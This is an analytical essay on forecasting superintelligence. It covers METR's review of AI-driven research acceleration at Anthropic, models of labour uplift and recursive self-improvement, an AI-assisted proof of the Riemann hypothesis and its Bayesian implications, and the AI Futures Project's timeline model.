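Readers can't weigh most of this for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR says the public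 has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

That judgment deserves some weight because METR's staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely, so they are less likely to have read their own opinion into ambiguous data. Their reasons were that research yields diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR could still have misread the data, and it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

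METR published a companion study the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version of the risk report, issued in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and that the company conceded the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

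In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that an earlier Anthropic risk report had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR found roughly this situation in October. A forecaster who waits for an AI that can do research alone may therefore notice the acceleration late.

### Why a faster researcher is not an equally faster company

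In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that in October the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, on average. A few months earlier, their answers for Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that. METR's estimate for the company is only 2x.

One reason for the difference is that people are poor judges of their own speed. METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because employees voted with emoji and gave the question little thought. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In an earlier Anthropic survey, the median employee reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

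Another reason is that people take on different work when AI makes it quick. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a project dashboard in 10 minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. The gain in speed is 30x. But the engineer would never have spent five hours on a dashboard. If it is worth only 20 minutes of ordinary work, the gain in value is 2x.

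Even a real 12-fold gain for every researcher would not make the company progress 12 times as fast, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. A project might take a week of programming and analysis and a week of waiting for a training run. If AI made the human part four times as fast, the project would take a week and a quarter instead of two weeks, which is 1.6 times as fast. Even if the human part took no time, the project would still take a week.

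Researchers can partly escape this limit by using the saved time to design better experiments or run smaller ones. A simple formula that allows for such substitution is

pace = (labour uplift)^a × (compute)^(1 − a)

where labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies each researcher's useful output, and both inputs are measured against what the company would otherwise have had. The exponent a is the importance of labour. Kwa, the METR researcher, cites Greenblatt for a value of about 0.55. With compute on its usual course, doubling the pace then takes a labour uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x. Redwood Research estimates that a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies a value of about 0.40.

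The formula has no ceiling, so with enough labour the pace can rise without limit. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other, a better formula is

pace = 1 / (0.55 / labour uplift + 0.45)

which can never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2x. The table compares the three versions.

| Labour uplift | Pace with a = 0.55 | Pace with a = 0.40 | Pace with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
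| 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.7x | 2.0x |
| 100x | 12.6x | 6.3x | 2.2x |

The three columns have similar values at low levels of uplift, so today's data can hardly distinguish between them. At 100x, the first column implies more than a year of historical progress every month, while the last implies that AI research never gets much faster than METR thinks it already is.

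The last column also happens to fit both the employees' claim of 12x and METR's estimate of 2x. If both figures were right, and nothing else had changed, Anthropic would be close to its ceiling. The polls are too weak to establish this, and METR saw no sign that compute for experiments would be a significant bottleneck in the coming year. Still, this reading of the evidence is the most favourable to a forecast of slow progress, and measuring labour uplift more carefully would help to test it.

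### Estimating labour uplift from lines of code

Kwa tries to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and their output depends equally on code and on everything else they do, then producing eight times as much code while doing the same amount of everything else makes them √8, or about 2.83, times as productive.

An obvious objection is that code may be of little use without more ideas and analysis to go with it. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula,

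U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where U is labour uplift, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is how much faster an hour of coding has become, and σ measures how easily code can replace other work. A low σ means that code and other work are needed together, like left and right shoes. For each σ, Kwa finds the g that would lead researchers to produce eight times as much code.

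| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes whether code can replace other work or is useful only alongside it. If code is useful only alongside other work, faster coding gives researchers a reason to spend less time on it, so only an enormous speed-up could explain eight times as much code. That speed-up would leave them far more time for everything else. If code can replace other work, researchers move into coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code.

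The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers using AI wrote about 1.83 times as much code per completed task, by a rough central estimate. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold. With that smaller increase, the uplift would fall to between 1.84x and 2.08x in a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than routine code. Researchers may also be writing code that adds little to their research, or writing it because they enjoy it.

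Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and says that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did. With a labour exponent of 0.55, that uplift gives a pace of about 1.7x.

Working backwards from the pace of progress to the labour uplift, METR's assessment gives a result similar to Kwa's estimate. If the pace is 2x and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8x. At the same exponent, that requires a labour uplift of 2.9x. The two estimates cover different months and use different data, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. With an exponent of 0.40, however, METR's figure would require an uplift of about 4.3x, well above Kwa's estimate.

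### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

The argument for a sudden arrival of superintelligence requires each generation of models to speed up research enough that the next generation arrives sooner. A one-time doubling of a company's pace would not be enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discuss a model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

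Two forces work against each other. Better models do more of the research, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more effort. The time for the next doubling of capability is

next doubling time = current doubling time × (growth in effort needed ÷ growth in effort available)

Suppose capability takes 12 months to double, and each doubling gives the company 1.5 times as much research effort. If each doubling needs 1.2 times as much effort as the last, the second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7. Seven doublings fit into the first four years. The arithmetic implies an infinite number within five years, so some physical limit must end the process, possibly after AI has far surpassed humans. If each doubling instead needs 1.8 times as much effort as the last, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of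 the research.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models with strong feedback, in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. METR's assessment of Anthropic offers some support for these models, because METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But coding agents could instead produce a single large gain that doubles the pace of progress for a year or two, then fades as the remaining improvements get harder. To distinguish these cases, forecasters need to know whether each new AI model brings a larger gain than the last, and Anthropic probably redacted the most relevant evidence.

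Growth in computing power adds to research effort even if AI gets no better at research. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually if compute has an exponent of 0.45. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5x, total research input would be about 5.1 times as large, which Kwa treats as research moving 5.1 times as fast. This overstates the acceleration relative to the past, because compute was also growing then and the remaining problems are getting harder.

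Mowshowitz extrapolates from METR's findings that AI may begin improving itself without human help in less than a year. For now, METR's evidence mostly concerns people working with AI. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, although staff at Anthropic described early signs of more independent work. Human researchers can supervise only so many agents, but a company that no longer needs them could run as many AI researchers as its computers allow. Labour uplift could then go from 3x to 100x even if each AI researcher were no better than before.

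### From a superhuman researcher to every domain

A company reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans. How long would such a system then need to produce AI that beats top experts at virtually everything?

Mowshowitz expects this to follow quickly. The best argument for this is that the lagging domains share many obstacles, so one discovery could help them all. If a new training method cut the number of examples a model needs a hundredfold, a domain that now needs 500 experts to write examples would need five. A method that let models learn on the job would help them in law, sales and hospital administration, even though these subjects have little to do with each other. Dwarkesh Patel's earlier date for superintelligence depends on this expectation.

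A SAR could also work on many domains at the same time. Human researchers are scarce, so they choose a few priorities, but copies of an AI could build simulations, write test problems and train judges for 50 domains in parallel. The total wait would then be the time the slowest domain takes, rather than the sum of the times for all of them. The copies and their experiments would still compete for the same computers. In the version of the model with a ceiling, extra copies would soon add almost nothing.

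The argument that AI will take years to get from coding to everything else rests mainly on the need for real-world feedback, which Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed think no simulator can replace. Some of that feedback is slow because outcomes take time to appear. If an AI has to learn which hiring decisions turned out well, and each decision takes six months to judge, then ten rounds of learning take five years however fast the AI thinks. Many copies can observe thousands of decisions in each round, and better analysis may reduce the ten rounds to three, but three rounds still take 18 months.

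Suppose the slowest domain still needs R years of research at the historical pace, plus W years of waiting for results that nobody can speed up. If research moves at p times the historical pace, the total delay is R/p + W years.

| Pace (p) | Research time if R = 8 years | Total with 3 months of waiting | Total with 2 years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4 years | 4.3 years | 6 years |
| 10x | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |
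| 50x | 0.16 years | 0.4 years | 2.2 years |

For AI to surpass humans in every domain within months, the pace must be very high and the waiting very short. Raising the pace from 10x to 50x saves less than eight months, while cutting the waiting from two years to three months saves 21 months. Much of the public debate is about the pace, but once the pace is high, disagreements about waiting affect the estimated date more.

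Those who expect months have two good replies. First, companies can start collecting the outcomes of real decisions before the SAR arrives. They already sell AI to law firms, hospitals and banks, and if they are allowed to keep the records, a SAR would start with years of decisions and their outcomes. Second, an AI may not need feedback from every profession to surpass the people in it. Human experts also learn from a limited number of cases, and Paul Christiano thinks that training inside a data centre could be enough to outcompete them. This second reply is persuasive for work that depends on reasoning from written material, but weaker for work such as negotiation, where much of what an expert knows comes from dealing with particular people.

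The answer also depends on the milestone. The AI Futures Project's test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) allows three months of preparation, so a system can pass if it can learn nearly all jobs in that time. That makes efficient learning the most important thing for a SAR to discover, and current gaps in particular skills less important.

A SAR could still be much better at improving AI on checkable tasks than on others. Researchers would probably have trained it on experiments with clear scores, and METR's evidence of faster progress comes from well-specified tasks. If this bias persisted, research could run at 10x in mathematics and programming but at 2x in domains where nobody can reliably measure improvement. The calculation above should therefore use the pace of research on the slowest domain, which may be far below the overall pace a company reports for its models.

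## What a breakthrough in mathematics says about superintelligence

Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, years or decades before most forecasters expected a proof. However, mathematics is one of the domains where AI improves fastest, and the date of superintelligence depends on the domains where it improves slowly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far a result in one domain should move a forecast about all of them.

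### How far one result should move a forecast

Consider two hypotheses. If progress is general, whatever produced a breakthrough in mathematics will soon improve AI at work such as negotiation and management. If progress is checkable-only, AI improves this quickly only where results are easy to judge. A forecaster who gives the general hypothesis a 30% chance puts its odds at 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by a ratio:

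new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if progress is general ÷ chance of the result if progress is checkable-only)

Suppose the forecaster thinks a major mathematics breakthrough this year has a probability of 0.6 if progress is general and 0.4 if progress is limited to domains where answers are easy to check. The second number is high because proofs are easy to check, which makes them easy to train on. A breakthrough would then multiply the odds that progress is general by 1.5, bringing them to 0.64, which is a probability of 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or 39%. A breakthrough in a hard-to-check domain, such as an AI that runs companies better than the best executives, would be much stronger evidence that progress is general.

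| What happens during the year | Chance if general | Chance if checkable-only | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics breakthrough | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Breakthrough in a hard-to-check domain | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 68% |
| Mathematics breakthrough, but none in a hard-to-check domain | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.83 | 26% |

In the last row, the forecaster is slightly less convinced that progress is general after a spectacular year for mathematics, because the lack of a breakthrough elsewhere outweighs the breakthrough in mathematics.

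A very surprising result in mathematics is not necessarily informative about the other domains. If the forecaster had given the breakthrough probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, it would have been a tenth as likely, but the ratio would still be 1.5 and the answer would still be 39%.

Repeated breakthroughs in the same domain also add much less evidence than the first, because once a model has proved one very hard theorem, it is likely to prove more under either hypothesis. If the second proof has a probability of 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.90 under the other, it raises the forecaster's estimate only from 39% to 40%. A forecaster who treated ten mathematics breakthroughs as independent evidence would instead multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and go from 30% to 96%.

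To estimate when superintelligence will arrive, the forecaster needs a separate forecast under each hypothesis. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2032 is 70% if progress is general and 20% if it is limited to checkable tasks. The overall chance starts at 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20%, or 35%. The mathematics breakthrough raises it to 40%, while the breakthrough in a hard-to-check field would raise it to 54%.

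### Olympiad medals and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual six-problem contest for school students. In 2022, Paul Christiano put the chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, put it at 16% or more. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament the same year, experts put it at 8.6% and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 2.3%. AI systems won silver in July 2024 and gold in July 2025, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

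Yudkowsky had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should have moved to two-to-one odds in Yudkowsky's favour. This is real evidence for his view, but far from decisive.

Soon after the medal, Ryan Greenblatt came to expect slower AI progress overall, cutting his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he bases the change on coding, where progress had been slower than he had thought possible, and doesn't discuss mathematics.

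FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems, shows how quickly AI went beyond school competitions. On its hardest level, Tier 4, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the early score would have been only about 9% without them, so the corrections explain little of the improvement.

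### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems are a harder test of AI than benchmark problems, which have known answers, but it takes more work to establish that the AI solved them. Some early claims were wrong or overstated, and anyone who changed their views because of the headlines had to change them back. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that the model had found existing solutions online that others had overlooked. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced a solution to another Erdős problem. That proof was correct, but the AI had solved the easier of two versions of the problem.

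The first result to impress specialists came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, called it the only interesting result that AI had so far produced on its own. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician then got a publicly available model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce the result. OpenAI had probably tried many Erdős problems before its model resolved one, so the breakthrough may reflect the amount of searching more than a sudden gain in ability.

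In September, OpenAI announced that it had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite values. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents. Two months after the announcement, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it, according to *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, an AFP report in Gulf News. It is also unclear how much of the idea was new. The ETV Bharat article reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had followed the route he and a colleague were already taking, though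 OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) has 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* gives 377. The sources may be counting different things. Mowshowitz reports that the release solved 90 problems on a list of the top 500, with an average of about three hours of computation per question. If OpenAI tried the whole list, its success rate was 18%, which is more useful than the totals because it accounts for failures.

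Many of the October manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. In late November, mathematicians were still working out which results were correct and which mattered, according to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only at inputs whose real part is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If the hypothesis is true, the prime numbers are spread as evenly as possible among the other numbers.

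Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by Claude that still improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. In October, the Fields medalist Terence Tao suggested 2050. The forecast on the website Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July and had moved to about 2035 just before the announcement, though Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many users don't update their forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

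The October release had included one strong hint, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis itself. *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and that he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

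Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published the proof as Lean code without a readable paper. This could have misled people if the checking program had a bug or the code proved something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, raised the second possibility in *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), but put the chance that the proof was correct at 98% to 99%.

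Mathematicians dealt with both problems within a day or two. Alpöge's theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. That statement comes from an earlier project, which Loeffler and Stoll described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. Several independent programs accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 modules and found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November.

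In early December, the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that these rules date from "a pre-AI era". Forecasters have no reason to wait for the decision, because the institute's caution has little to do with whether the proof is correct.

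The checks do not show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right way to extend them, and that Claude then took over and went beyond the mathematics Alpöge had mastered. The project took about six weeks. If his account is right, the proof is evidence that Claude can carry out a promising approach with extraordinary skill, and weaker evidence that it could have chosen the approach alone, an ability closer to research taste.

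### What the results imply outside mathematics

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, thinks the proof shows that superintelligence is arriving. In Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he argues that the hardest problems in nearly every academic field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI is now intelligent enough to beat the best humans at them. He says it still needs "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". As a precedent, he cites OpenAI's o3, which began to excel at competition mathematics in December 2024, and the work researchers did over the next two years to supply the knowledge and tools that let models excel at coding and cybersecurity.

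Wang's precedent is weaker than it looks because coding and cybersecurity, like mathematics, have results that can be checked. He also puts all tasks on one scale of difficulty, but a task that is hard for people can be easy for AI, and vice versa. The obstacles he sets aside are largely the same ones that hold back the slow domains now, so everything he says about intelligence is compatible with know-how and experimentation taking another ten years.

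Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself, so his argument does not depend on progress being general. The two-hypothesis calculation above leaves this out, because it assumes that the chance of superintelligence stays at 20% if progress is checkable-only. If the proof persuades the forecaster that checkable skills alone might be enough to automate AI research, and that 20% becomes 30%, the overall chance rises from 40% to 46%. This increase of about six points is larger than the original update of five. The mathematics results may therefore matter more for what they suggest about AI research than about generality, provided that enough of AI research is checkable.

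Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to claims of superintelligence by pointing to driving and robotics. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while AI still can't drive everywhere without help after billions of hours of data. Other users objected that the teenager has had 17 years to learn how the world works, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's point about data applies to any domain where examples are scarce, even though superintelligence doesn't require driving.

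So far, AI's progress in mathematics has spread mainly to neighbouring fields. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests that AI will advance most easily where deduction settles questions and least easily where experiments do. Theoretical computer science, which is also deductive, has had a run of major results. Results in physics are mixed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt at a realistic quantum theory of gravity, but this is poor evidence of a limit because no human has succeeded either. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said the week of the proof felt like the start of a singularity but hoped it would affect only "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

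Mathematics also has parts that are hard to check, and AI has done worse at them. A proof checker doesn't test whether a proof explains anything or whether the question was interesting. Tao says in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof. He may have spoken too early, because Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from about 17 million lines to 76,000, and Defector reports that some Fields medallists are starting to understand it. If AI soon writes explanations that mathematicians find illuminating, that would be better evidence of general progress than proving another theorem.

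A forecaster can also limit an update to the kind of task that produced the evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at easily checked programming projects that would take people years or decades, as long as they need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it expects AI to manage only tasks that would take people hours or days. After the Riemann proof, the probability on prediction markets that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem in mathematics, before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the market overreacted, though he also thinks 5% had been too low. The proof barely changed his own view of AI, because he had already made most of the update after earlier results in mathematics.

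### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Predictions by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra allow a comparison between mathematics and other domains. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she chose two tasks for each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored her predictions on 13 August, with help from two AI models.

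| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
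| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done, but possible by year end |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |

Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, after every system had failed the hardest problem the year before. It is unclear whether AI had also met the prediction about writing a research paper. It had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper alone. She thinks it had met the prediction in spirit.

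Mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's expectations, games were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on schedule. Overall, she estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This is some evidence for general progress, because a good film or game is hard to score automatically. The wedding milestone is evidence against it. Cotra thinks companies have a strong incentive to sell such a service and that she would have heard of a successful case, so the absence of one probably reflects a lack of reliability and judgment.

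In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms the best human expert in any domain. She does not think faster progress on the milestones should automatically raise these numbers. One of her reasons is that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Her list therefore probably makes progress look more general than it is. She scored the list three months before the Riemann proof, but including the proof would only have widened the lead of the area that was already furthest ahead.

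### Why this differs from chess and Go

Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997 and the best Go players since 2016, but the systems that did so could do little else. Deep Blue, which won at chess in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions and evaluated them with rules specific to chess. Its victory was about equally likely whether or not general AI was near, so the ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1. AlphaGo's victory was somewhat more informative because its learning methods worked on other problems, but researchers had to build and train a new system for each one.

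Unlike chess programs, the models that now solve mathematical problems can also write software, answer medical questions and plan trips. OpenAI said that a general language model, rather than a program built for the purpose, had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. Because these models use shared parameters for different tasks, a gain in mathematics can improve their other abilities, which was not possible with chess programs. The experiments on small models suggest that this transfer is often weak, so the ratio for the mathematics results should be only slightly above 1.

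Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject even this in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which appeared before most of the results of 2026. They argue that correct solutions to open problems are still performance on individual tasks, while general intelligence means flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. This is a fair objection to calling a model generally intelligent because it proved a theorem, but a weaker reason to ignore the theorem, because anyone with access to the model can test it on unfamiliar work. The most informative experiment would be to give the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis and the version before it the same negotiations to conduct, business plans to write and weddings to organise, and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

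## A forecast that starts from coding: the AI Futures Project's model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts of superintelligence mainly on evidence about coding. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, estimates when AI will automate coding, how soon AI would then take over the rest of AI research, and how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the group runs the model many times with different values to get a distribution of dates. Each forecaster then adjusts that distribution using their own judgment. The group said when it released the model that data support only some of the input values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

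### From computing power to automated coding

AI becomes more capable in the model as effective compute grows, and the part of that growth that comes from software follows

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

where S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and β measures how much harder improvements get as the easy ones run out. Research effort is the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by the research taste of whoever chooses them. AI coders raise the number of experiments, although computing power also limits it.

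If β is 1 and AI permanently doubles research effort, efficiency at first grows twice as fast as before. Growth then slows towards the old rate as efficiency approaches twice the level the old trend would have produced. In its previous model, the group overlooked this slowdown and implicitly assumed that doubling the effort would double the growth rate forever.

To predict when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, forecasters must also decide how capable an AC has to be. The December version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon at 80% success until it reached a threshold. Nobody knows the right threshold, and in the December post Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether an AC would need 100 years.

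The shape of the curve is just as uncertain. The group prefers a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. Its reason is that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would be an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches one. The table shows how the two choices interact for a hypothetical AI that has an 80% horizon of one hour today and will double it in the next four months. A year here means 2,000 working hours.

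| Horizon an AC needs | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.4 | 30 months | 22 months |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 44 months | 27 months |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 50 months | 29 months |
| 100 years | 17.6 | 70 months | 34 months |

With steady doublings, the choice between a one-month and a 100-year horizon changes the date by more than three years. On the superexponential curve it changes the date by only one year, because any number of doublings fits into 40 months. The forecast looks robust only because the assumed curve almost entirely determines the date. Even an AI with a one-second horizon today would reach a one-year horizon in 36 months on that curve, nine months after the AI with a one-hour horizon.

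Kokotajlo reported that replacing the superexponential curve in the real model with a steady exponential delayed AC's predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI models, the prediction was 2030.

The physicist titotal (2025) had already criticized the group's earlier model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. In titotal's field, a model is expected to have a strong conceptual justification or to have passed tests against existing data before anyone acts on it, and titotal thought this one had done neither. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project answers that it never told people to trust the model completely and that it uses other evidence itself. That fairly describes how the forecasters work, but it doesn't defend the model. Eli Lifland,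 one of the model's builders, had put his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030 when the model gave December 2028, because he suspected it contained mistakes he hadn't found, and he later said he was glad he had chosen the later date.

### Coding uplift and revenue

Of the two alternatives to the time horizon that the group added in August 2026, it prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Lifland and colleagues assume that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially, which gives

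months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at AC. The excess over 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter.

| Estimates | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
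|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32x at AC, as in the full model | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift already 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift only 1.04x, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |

The threshold now matters much less than it did when the forecast assumed steady growth in the time horizon, which is why the group prefers this method. But the forecast date depends heavily on how much AI helps today. The lowest estimates, uplifts of 1.04x to 1.2x, come from a METR study, and the highest, fourfold, comes from a staff survey. METR thought its estimates were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

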